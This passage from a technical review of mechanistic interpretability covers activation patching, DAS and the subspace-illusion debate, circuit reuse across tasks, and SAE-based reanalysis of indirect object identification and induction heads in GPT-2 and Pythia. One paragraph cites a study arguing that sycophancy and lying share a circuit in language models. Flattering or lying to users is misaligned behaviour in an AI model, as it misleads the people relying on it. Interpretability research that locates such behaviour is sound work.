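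A second experiment tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The variable was the order of the names. A nonlinear map reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out examples even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Finding the variable along directions, as a linear map does, is therefore much better evidence about the trained model than finding it with a very flexible map.

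The nonlinear maps stayed at around 50 percent accuracy on one algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were too small. Using only linear maps, however, would miss any variable that a model stores in a nonlinear way. Researchers can check a map by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model. If the accuracy is just as high there, the map is probably supplying the variable.

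### The subspace illusion

A successful patch can mislead even when it changes only a single direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found directions inside MLP layers that change a model's output when patched, although patching the whole layer does not change it. They call this an interpretability illusion.

It requires both a disconnected direction and a dormant direction. A disconnected direction varies with the property of interest, but later layers don't use it. A dormant direction has the same value on all normal inputs, but would affect the output if something changed it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant. The activation is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another. Later layers use only the second coordinate, which is 0 in both cases.

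Now patch from the second input into the first along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of the two activations onto $v$ are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$(-1,\ 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(1,\ 1) = (0,\ 1)$$

| What is patched | New activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
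| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal has an effect. It picks up the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and writes half of it into the second, where no normal input would have put it. Patching the other way round gives (0, −1), so the value that later layers read follows the property in both directions. A method such as DAS, which looks for any direction with the right effect on the output, would be rewarded for finding this one. The effect is strongest when the two ingredients have equal weight. For a direction at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected axis, the change along the dormant axis is

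$$\Delta \cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the inputs, here 2. The product is largest at 45 degrees.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP's down projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual coordinates, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in the MLP neurons of layer 8 that encodes which of the two names comes first in a sentence. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass this information through the residual stream and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues measured how far patching reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended result.

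| What is patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned with DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the down projection's output. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three interventions had similar effects. No part of the stream is completely disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that doesn't directly affect three important attention heads. Everything that reaches later layers at that token must pass through the residual stream, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. The researchers therefore recommend searching for directions in the stream, as the benchmark mostly does.

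The researchers also replaced the MLP with one that had random weights, trained a direction on its activations, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. So a layer that has learned nothing can appear to encode the order of the names if it sits between the components that write this information and those that read it. The researchers therefore expect the illusion to be common.

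The MLP direction weakened the model's preference but reversed only 4.2 percent of its answers. The effect on answers was much clearer in factual recall. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a direction for each pair. Patching along that direction could make the model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect.

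They also proved that for any such patch, there is an edit to the weights of the down projection that has the same effect at that token. This helps explain an earlier finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that one can successfully edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that the effect is real and will be common, but deny that it is an illusion. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part. In their view, the experiments reveal facts about the network's geometry.

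To support this, Wu and colleagues apply the test to a small network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. Both sides agree that the third value carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. Removing the disconnected part of the third value's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives only 1.8, so the test seems to reject a direction that both sides accept.

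This result depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Scaling it to unit length gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write that scaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the algebra shows the opposite. The example still doesn't show that the test works, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects the output leaves a vector on the same line. The output of a real MLP layer has hundreds of coordinates, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

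The other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result on names, with an accuracy of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They interpreted the 4 percent as a failure to find anything. A fall in the logit difference can look large even when nothing important has changed. For example, a model that moves from 50.5 to 50.25 percent confidence loses about half of its logit difference. But GPT-2 small starts with an average difference of about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, and a 46.7 percent fall leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

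Accuracy can also miss real contributions. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0 percent. But when they trained on the heads together, leaving out heads 6 and 10 caused the largest drops, and earlier work had identified both as carrying the information. A score of 4 percent therefore doesn't prove that the MLP direction does nothing.

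Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. A direction trained on one pair of facts only has to produce one answer, so it may fit an algorithm that always returns that answer. They argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. Makelov and colleagues had done this in the names experiment, testing on new names, objects and sentence templates. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, later co-wrote the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

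The two sides still disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the value that later layers read from 0 to −1. One could therefore say that the layer contains two copies of the variable whose effects cancel, and that patching one diagonal separates them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also admit that in their three-value network, rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one.

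The two descriptions of the example predict the same result for every patch, so no patch can decide between them. Makelov and colleagues prefer theirs because they treat heads and MLP layers as meaningful boundaries, and patching the whole MLP layer has no effect. That argument is much weaker for someone who gives whole components no special status. Both sides can agree that patching the direction changes the output, but they disagree about whether the model normally uses the direction to pass on the order of the names.

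## Whether circuits are stable across examples and specific to a task

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still describe it poorly. This can happen if the model uses different units on every example, so that no single circuit describes the task, or if it needs the same units for every task, so that the circuit reveals little about this one. Li and Subramani tested for both problems and found one when they analysed components and the other when they analysed neurons.

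### Reuse, necessity and specificity

The study covers six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification (the sentences about Mary and John), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have up to 4 billion parameters.

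Li and Subramani scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP on each of 1,000 examples per task and took the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit $S$ contained the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They built these circuits from components and again from MLP neurons, then zero-ablated them on 200 other examples.

Reuse measures consistency. It is the average share of an example's circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit:

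$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity compares the accuracy after ablating $S$ with the accuracy after ablating a control set $R$, drawn at random from the units outside $S$ and meant to match it in size and in types of unit:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{acc(R) - acc(S)}{acc(\varnothing)}$$

where $acc(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the intact model. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from ablating the circuits of the other five.

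Suppose a model gets 90 percent of additions right. Accuracy falls to 30 percent after ablating the addition circuit, to 75 percent after ablating a random set, and to 60 percent on average after ablating another task's circuit. Necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 30, so the specificity gap is 30 points.

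| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits varied little across examples, but with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, although only a small part of each example's circuit recurred in others. The same contrast appeared with mean ablation, where the EAP-IG difference in damage between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

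SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested only on Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3 percent of the model's original accuracy for features, 29.7 percent for neurons, and −0.2 percent for components. Feature circuits had only a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, in large part because of how the units were selected. Feature circuits included the top 10 percent of features with a non-zero score, about 1,100 to 3,100 per example, while neuron circuits included the top 10 percent of all neurons, about 24,000.

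Indirect object identification was the exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 SAE features that recurred across examples also left accuracy unchanged. But ablating each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. A circuit built only from recurring components can therefore leave out the part of the computation that produces the answer.

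### How much follows from counting

Some of the contrast between components and neurons would appear even if tasks used neurons at random. Suppose that each of two tasks uses a random 10 percent of a model's neurons. They share 1 percent of all neurons, and together they use 19 percent, so the overlap is 1/19, or about 5 percent. In general, two random sets that each contain a fraction $p$ of the units have an overlap of

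$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so each task would use about 920 neurons in every block. An analyst who counted blocks would report that the tasks overlap completely.

The choice of unit can also change measured reuse. If each example uses a different random tenth of a block's neurons, the block takes part in every example, but each neuron takes part in only about a tenth of them, below the threshold of one half for counting as reused. Reuse would be 100 percent for blocks and zero for neurons, even though the model's computation is the same in both analyses.

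Li and Subramani ranked components by score instead of counting every block that contained an important neuron, but the ranking has a similar effect. Because the down projection is linear, a block's attribution score is the sum of its neurons' scores, so the block can stay near the top while the neurons responsible change. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and the top 10 percent is 24 of them. EAP-IG ranks nearly all of the 26 MLP blocks above the heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, which is an overlap of at least 0.85. The measured overlaps between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for logical expressions and indirect object identification were identical, but we can learn very little about the tasks from these overlaps.

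The numbers of MLP blocks and heads in each circuit explain less of the overlap in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 MLP blocks among 700 components. Two tasks' circuits shared about 30 components on average, out of about 87 that appeared in either circuit. If each circuit had drawn the same numbers of blocks and heads at random, they would have shared about 16 components, only two of them heads. The circuits contained 20 blocks on average, so at least ten of the shared components must have been heads, several times the number expected by chance.

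Counting also explains part of the ablation results. Ablating two nearly identical circuits must do nearly identical damage, so the tiny EAP-IG gaps in Gemma add almost no information beyond the overlaps. Counting doesn't explain the large gaps for neurons, because ablating either of two sets with no neurons in common could do equal damage to a task if both sets did general work. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of it on the three multiple-choice tasks, while ablating another task's neurons removed 26 to 31 percent. This is good evidence of specificity, though it also shows that much of the damage is general.

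Counting also can't explain the RelP results. RelP's component circuits overlapped less across tasks, at about 0.38, so their effects could have been task-specific. Yet the specificity gaps in the Llama and Qwen models were between −1.0 and 1.1 points, compared with about 13 points in the two Gemma models. Li and Subramani also split pairs of EAP-IG circuits into shared and exclusive components and ablated each part separately. Ablating the exclusive components usually damaged other tasks as much as their own. Overlap within the pair can't explain this, although some of these components may also have belonged to the circuits of the remaining tasks. For addition, however, ablating the exclusive components removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so components can be task-specific, at least for addition.

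The necessity scores for components are less reliable when the control set has fewer MLP blocks than the circuit, because ablating the circuit may do more damage just by removing more of these blocks. EAP-IG's circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain between 19 and 24 of the 26 blocks, which leaves at most seven for the control. RelP's circuits in the same model contain at most 11 blocks, so the control can match them fully, and necessity is 0.11 instead of 0.47.

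### Two methods on one task

EAP-IG and RelP often chose different components for the same task. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selected about 21 MLP blocks and one head, and RelP selected about four MLP blocks and 17 heads. Whether the behaviour looks like an MLP computation or an attention computation therefore depends on which method is used.

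At the component level, the choice of scoring method affected a circuit more than the choice of task did. Comparing an EAP-IG circuit from one paper with a RelP circuit from another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods. The scoring method mattered less for neurons, where the two methods had an overlap of 0.16 on the same task, while different tasks under one method had an average overlap of at most 0.12. The main contrast between components and neurons holds under each method separately.

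### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can differ because the model computes two things differently, or because it has several routes to the same result and the circuit search happened to keep different ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by holding the task fixed and varying only how often the words appeared in the training data. Each input consisted of five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the models had to produce the target.

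They used a search method, ACDC, which removes a connection between components if replacing the signal it carries barely changes the model's output. They ran it on four frequency bands and a mixed condition, three times each, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable, so it could be mistaken for evidence that rare words have their own mechanism.

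Tests of what the connections do, however, suggested that their effects are not specific to one band. Makou and colleagues began with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. They also swapped residual-stream activations between examples. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in target at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the words came from the same band.

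The same procedure can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on one rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

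Whole circuits for rarer and more common words weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits for common words scored 72 percent on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may explain this. A replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer, but no consistent difference in circuit size. This evidence covers only the connections between components, so word-frequency bands could still differ in the features those connections carry.

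Two methods that disagree may also have found circuits of different quality. When Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes, it agreed with ACDC on 28 to 60 percent of connections. But in the four larger models, its circuits were only 2 to 15 percent accurate, compared with 88 to 96 percent for ACDC. Even with accurate methods, there may be no single circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a theorem on the existence of circuits for the same task that share no parts.

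Counting whole components would have hidden most of this. A test that keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component lets through signals that the circuit doesn't include. In the largest model, keeping all of these connections raised the score of the connections common to all conditions by 85 points.

### Connections as the unit

The choice between components and connections can also change whether tasks look separate. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used EAP-IG to compare connections in five models, including Gemma 2 2B, where component circuits had overlapped almost completely. The circuits grouped mainly by domain, either arithmetic or language. Addition, subtraction and multiplication used similar circuits whether the problem was in digits or in words, but asking the model to spell out the same expression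 instead of solving it gave a different circuit.

Low overlap alone could reflect interchangeable routes, so Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept the connections in task B's circuit, replaced the signals on all other connections with those from a corrupted prompt, and measured performance on task A. Arithmetic circuits did not support the linguistic tasks, even when the linguistic task was to parse a sentence structured like an arithmetic expression. This is much stronger evidence of separation than low overlap. It doesn't contradict Li and Subramani, because a model can pass different signals through the same MLP blocks for different tasks.

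*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same difference between units. Overlap between tasks stayed high for components but was lower for connections in larger models, which the paper attributes to larger models spreading a computation over many equivalent routes. A task may also be too broad a category to have a single circuit. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another, for instance when the sentence structure changes. In the copying task, changing how common the words are didn't cause this failure, so researchers need to test transfer for each kind of variation.

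### Shared heads and shared mechanisms

Researchers often take shared heads as a sign that two tasks share a mechanism. In the best-known case, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. One task was indirect object identification. In the other, the prompt describes coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads found in at least one of the circuits, 25 (78 percent) were in both.

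This overlap is too large to be chance, since the circuits had 29 and 28 heads out of 384, and random sets of that size would share about two. MLP blocks can't explain it either, because the comparison covered only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks, naming a country's capital and completing a date with a later year. Between 17 and 25 percent of the components in those circuits also belonged to the original two circuits. These percentages are relative to the size of the new circuit. Calculated the same way as the 78 percent, they would be about 7 to 10 percent.

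Li and Subramani object that overlap doesn't distinguish a shared algorithm from units that every task needs. In their own study, three attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. One of them sent 34 percent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 percent to the names in indirect object identification. A head that gathers whatever information the prompt makes relevant could serve both tasks even if the tasks share no algorithm. The low overlap with capitals and dates partly answers this objection for GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the 25 shared heads and measuring the damage to unrelated tasks would test it more directly.

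An intervention provides better evidence than the overlap. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly, though it always named one of the three colours in the question. In indirect object identification, "inhibition" heads keep later "mover" heads from copying the wrong name. The same inhibition heads were active on the colour questions but spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues intervened on three inhibition heads and one head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Making all four attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7 percent.

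The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used their knowledge of which answers were wrong to modify the heads. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, and changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5 percent. So the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works on both kinds of prompt. But the inhibition heads don't help the unmodified model with the colour questions, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism could serve both tasks.

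Two tasks can also share a mechanism without sharing heads. The two tasks had five of their ten most important heads in common in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the heads that GPT-2 XL used for names behaved the same way on the colour questions, though they weren't among the most important there. Similarly, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the heads that carried out indirect object identification in Pythia models changed during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

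*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. To test the overlap against chance, it selects the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each behaviour, so that two random selections would share about one head. It also uses separate content for the two behaviours, so that heads don't qualify just because they respond to the same text. In the largest models, the shared heads were enough to produce the effect but weren't uniquely necessary, so other heads must also be able to produce it.

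## Indirect object identification and induction: attention heads against features

Indirect object identification is one of the most studied behaviours of language models, which makes it unusually well suited to comparing units of analysis on the same computation. Wang and colleagues explained it using attention heads, and later groups reanalysed it using SAE features and learned directions. For this task and for induction, a simpler behaviour that uses some of the same heads, later accounts have variously added detail to the first account, filled in something it omitted, or contradicted it.

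### Twenty-six heads and one sentence

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues trace the answer "Mary" through 26 heads in seven classes. Five of the classes carry out the main computation:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the word after it, because previous token heads have copied information about "John" there. Both groups write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with some information about where it first occurred.
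2. At "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) attend to the second "John" and bring this signal to the end of the sentence.
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", use the signal in their queries. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which do little until someone ablates the ordinary ones. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three ordinary name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because later heads took over the copying, an extreme case of self-repair.

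They found the circuit by path patching, which replaces only what one head sends to a chosen destination. The replacement comes from a sentence with three unrelated names, and the other heads keep their original outputs. Starting from the logits, they found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest direct effects in favour of the right name. They then looked for heads that affected the queries of these three, found the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and continued back towards the input in the same way.

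Separate tests supported the heads' proposed roles. The name movers gave "Mary" 59 percent of their attention on average. When the researchers simulated a name mover that attended only to one name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", mentioning Mary twice should also cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent with an extra sentence about John.

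On ordinary versions of the sentence, the model ranks "Mary" above "John" 99.3 percent of the time, although a third word may rank above both. Researchers still use the task partly because the model makes enough mistakes to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests whether sparse features reveal these mistakes, and reports that the model's accuracy was 79.7 percent.

The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues kept intact. They found that ablating any single block except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later blocks together destroyed the behaviour. An account in terms of heads therefore omits something necessary. Work on neurons has not yet supplied the missing part, since Li and Subramani could ablate their neuron circuit for this task without losing accuracy.

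### The unexplained position signal

Wang and colleagues tested what the four S-inhibition heads write by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the names but kept their positions, and others swapped the positions of the two names. This separated a token signal (which name is repeated) from a position signal (where that name first occurred). The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

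| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7 percent of the original logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

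But "position" could mean several things. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of John. They had patched in signals from sentences with longer openings, and the logit difference had hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), which rules out a count from the start of the text. This doesn't establish that the signal is distance, because a longer opening preserves the order of the names and the words around them as well as the distance. They said they had no complete answer and named this among the most interesting questions for later work.

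The researchers traced the signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads with activations from sentences with altered positions had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences in which only the names were changed had less than 8 percent of that effect.

### Whether the name followed "and"

Kissane and colleagues answered the question with the SAEs they had trained on attention outputs. The share of a feature that each head writes, calculated earlier from the slices of the feature's direction, is the same for every input. To see which heads activate feature $i$ on a particular input, one can split up the encoder's calculation instead:

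$$f_i^{pre} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the output of head $k$ before the output matrix, $w_{i,k}$ is the matching slice of the encoder direction, and $f_i^{pre}$ is the feature's activation before the bias and the ReLU. If three heads contribute 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3 and the rest contribute nothing, $f_i^{pre}$ is 2.2, and most of it comes from the first head. Since each $z_k$ is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, the total also splits by token if the attention weights are held fixed. For example, a feature active at the second "John" might get most of its activation from the first "John".

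Kissane and colleagues rewrote the output of the layer 5 heads at the second "John" as a sum of SAE features and an error term, then zero-ablated the features one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when ablated. Ablating the error term had a minor effect by comparison.

All three features responded to repeated tokens and seemed to depend on an earlier "and". One mattered most for sentences like the example, where the repeated name first appeared after "and". The other two mattered when the name first appeared before "and", as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The most important features in layers 3 and 6 followed a similar pattern. These results suggested that the position signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

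They tested the idea without the SAEs by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the name, using two sets of prompts. The first set changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The second set changed only the word "and". On the scale below, 0 is the result of setting these outputs to zero.

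| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| Names, opening and distance between mentions all changed | 93% |
| "and" replaced with "plus" | 68% |
| "and" replaced with "with" | 47% |
| "and" replaced with "alongside" | 43% |
| "and" replaced with a comma | 35% |
| "and" replaced with "besides" | 33% |
| "and" replaced with "including" | 29% |

The first row contradicts the guess about distance but not the circuit of heads, because the same heads still send a position signal by the same route. Analyzing features refined the account by showing what the signal contains. The test needed only whole attention layers and different prompts, so a researcher could have run it without an SAE, but would have had to think of varying the word "and".

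Kissane and colleagues' proposal that "and" alone determines the signal goes slightly beyond the evidence. "Plus", which has a similar role in the sentence, kept far more of the effect than "including". The layer 3 feature also responds to names or words joined with "or". The heads may detect a broader class of joining words, with "and" as the clearest case.

The features also complicate the label "S-inhibition". Kissane and colleagues traced one route from the layer 5 features through head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. In the example sentence, the signal lowers 9.9's attention score for the name after "and", which is John. When the names come in the other order, the signal raises the score for the name after "and", which is now Mary. In that second case, head 8.6 promotes the right name rather than suppressing the wrong one. The earlier measurements could easily miss this because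 attention weights sum to one, so a higher score for Mary reduces John's share.

Eight pairs of features accounted for 62 percent of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts, and terms involving SAE error accounted for about 15 percent. For this route, the feature analysis therefore supports the claim that the head matters but contradicts part of the head's description.

Kissane and colleagues couldn't build a complete circuit from features, so only the account based on heads covers the computation all the way from the prompt to the answer. Their SAEs worked well on this task in layers 1 to 6 but had large errors in layer 0 and from layer 7 onward, where the S-inhibition heads and name movers are. They suspect that the later layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most names are too rare in the training text for an SAE to learn their features.

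### Dictionaries with known meanings

One can also build a dictionary without an SAE if one already knows which variables matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the heads in the circuit. They described each prompt by its indirect object, its subject and the order of the two names, and approximated an activation as

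$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{Pos}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all prompts. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on prompts with that indirect object, minus $\bar{a}$. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's.

Makelov and colleagues compared these edits with patching in the real activation from the altered sentence. The two gave the same prediction more than 80 percent of the time, except for some edits to the subject, where making no change often gave the same prediction too. So a few directions can separate the variables inside the heads' activations. But we can't use these prompts to separate the order of the names from their relation to "and", because every template joins the names with that word.

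This dictionary revealed a difference between heads that the original circuit analysis grouped together. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 reduce their attention to the repeated name, as expected. Head 10.0 reduces its attention to both names and uses their order to choose between them. It gets its information about the indirect object from 9.6 and 9.9, which have already copied that name to the last token. All three heads still move names, so this finding is another refinement of the original circuit.

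SAEs did much worse on the same heads. Makelov and colleagues trained some only on prompts for this task and others on general web text. With the task-specific SAEs, they could edit the order of the names by changing two to six features, but they could edit the indirect object only slightly. The SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 features or more, and did no better than task-specific SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.

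Part of the problem was that a strong variable could hide a weaker one, which Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. The queries of head 10.0 contain both names, and ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs often learned a feature for every indirect object but never for more than 22 subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned features for more subjects. Anyone who relied on the SAE alone might have concluded that these queries did not contain the subject's name, but the dictionary with known meanings showed that they did.

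The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features without a clear meaning. Retraining with a different seed or different data produced similar splits more often than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain them.

### Position and token in separate heads

Mueller and colleagues returned to the two signals in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They first tried assigning each signal to whole S-inhibition heads. The best assignment put the position signal in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal in head 8.10. They then let each signal occupy only part of the heads' outputs and compared the model's logit difference after a swap with the one a simple linear formula predicted.

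| What is swapped | Error for position | Error for token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Coordinates chosen by a mask | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Directions learned with DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

These are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Learned directions reduced the error by 10 percent for position and 26 percent for the token. The claim that different heads carry the two signals is therefore a useful approximation that learned directions refine. Even the lowest errors correspond to a typical miss of about 1.5 in the logit difference, so none of the units isolates the signals cleanly. Some of DAS's advantage could come from the subspace illusion.

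### Two induction heads

Induction means continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head at the second "A" attends to "B" and raises the score for "B" as the next token. It can find "B" because an earlier head has copied information about "A" to that position. In the Mary and John circuit, induction heads attend in the same way, but later heads use their output to locate the repeated name rather than to predict "went".

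Models often contain many induction heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 small has two in the same layer, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and the second looks redundant if one judges them only by whether they attend to the right token in a repeated pattern. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten SAE features most concentrated in each head. The features for 5.1 responded when at least two tokens matched, as in "A B C ... A B", where "C" comes next.

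They then ran two tests without an SAE. In repeated sequences of random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the predicted token after a single match. Head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 after one match and more than 0.7 after two or more. In real text with longer matches, they replaced the earlier token so that only one match was left. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

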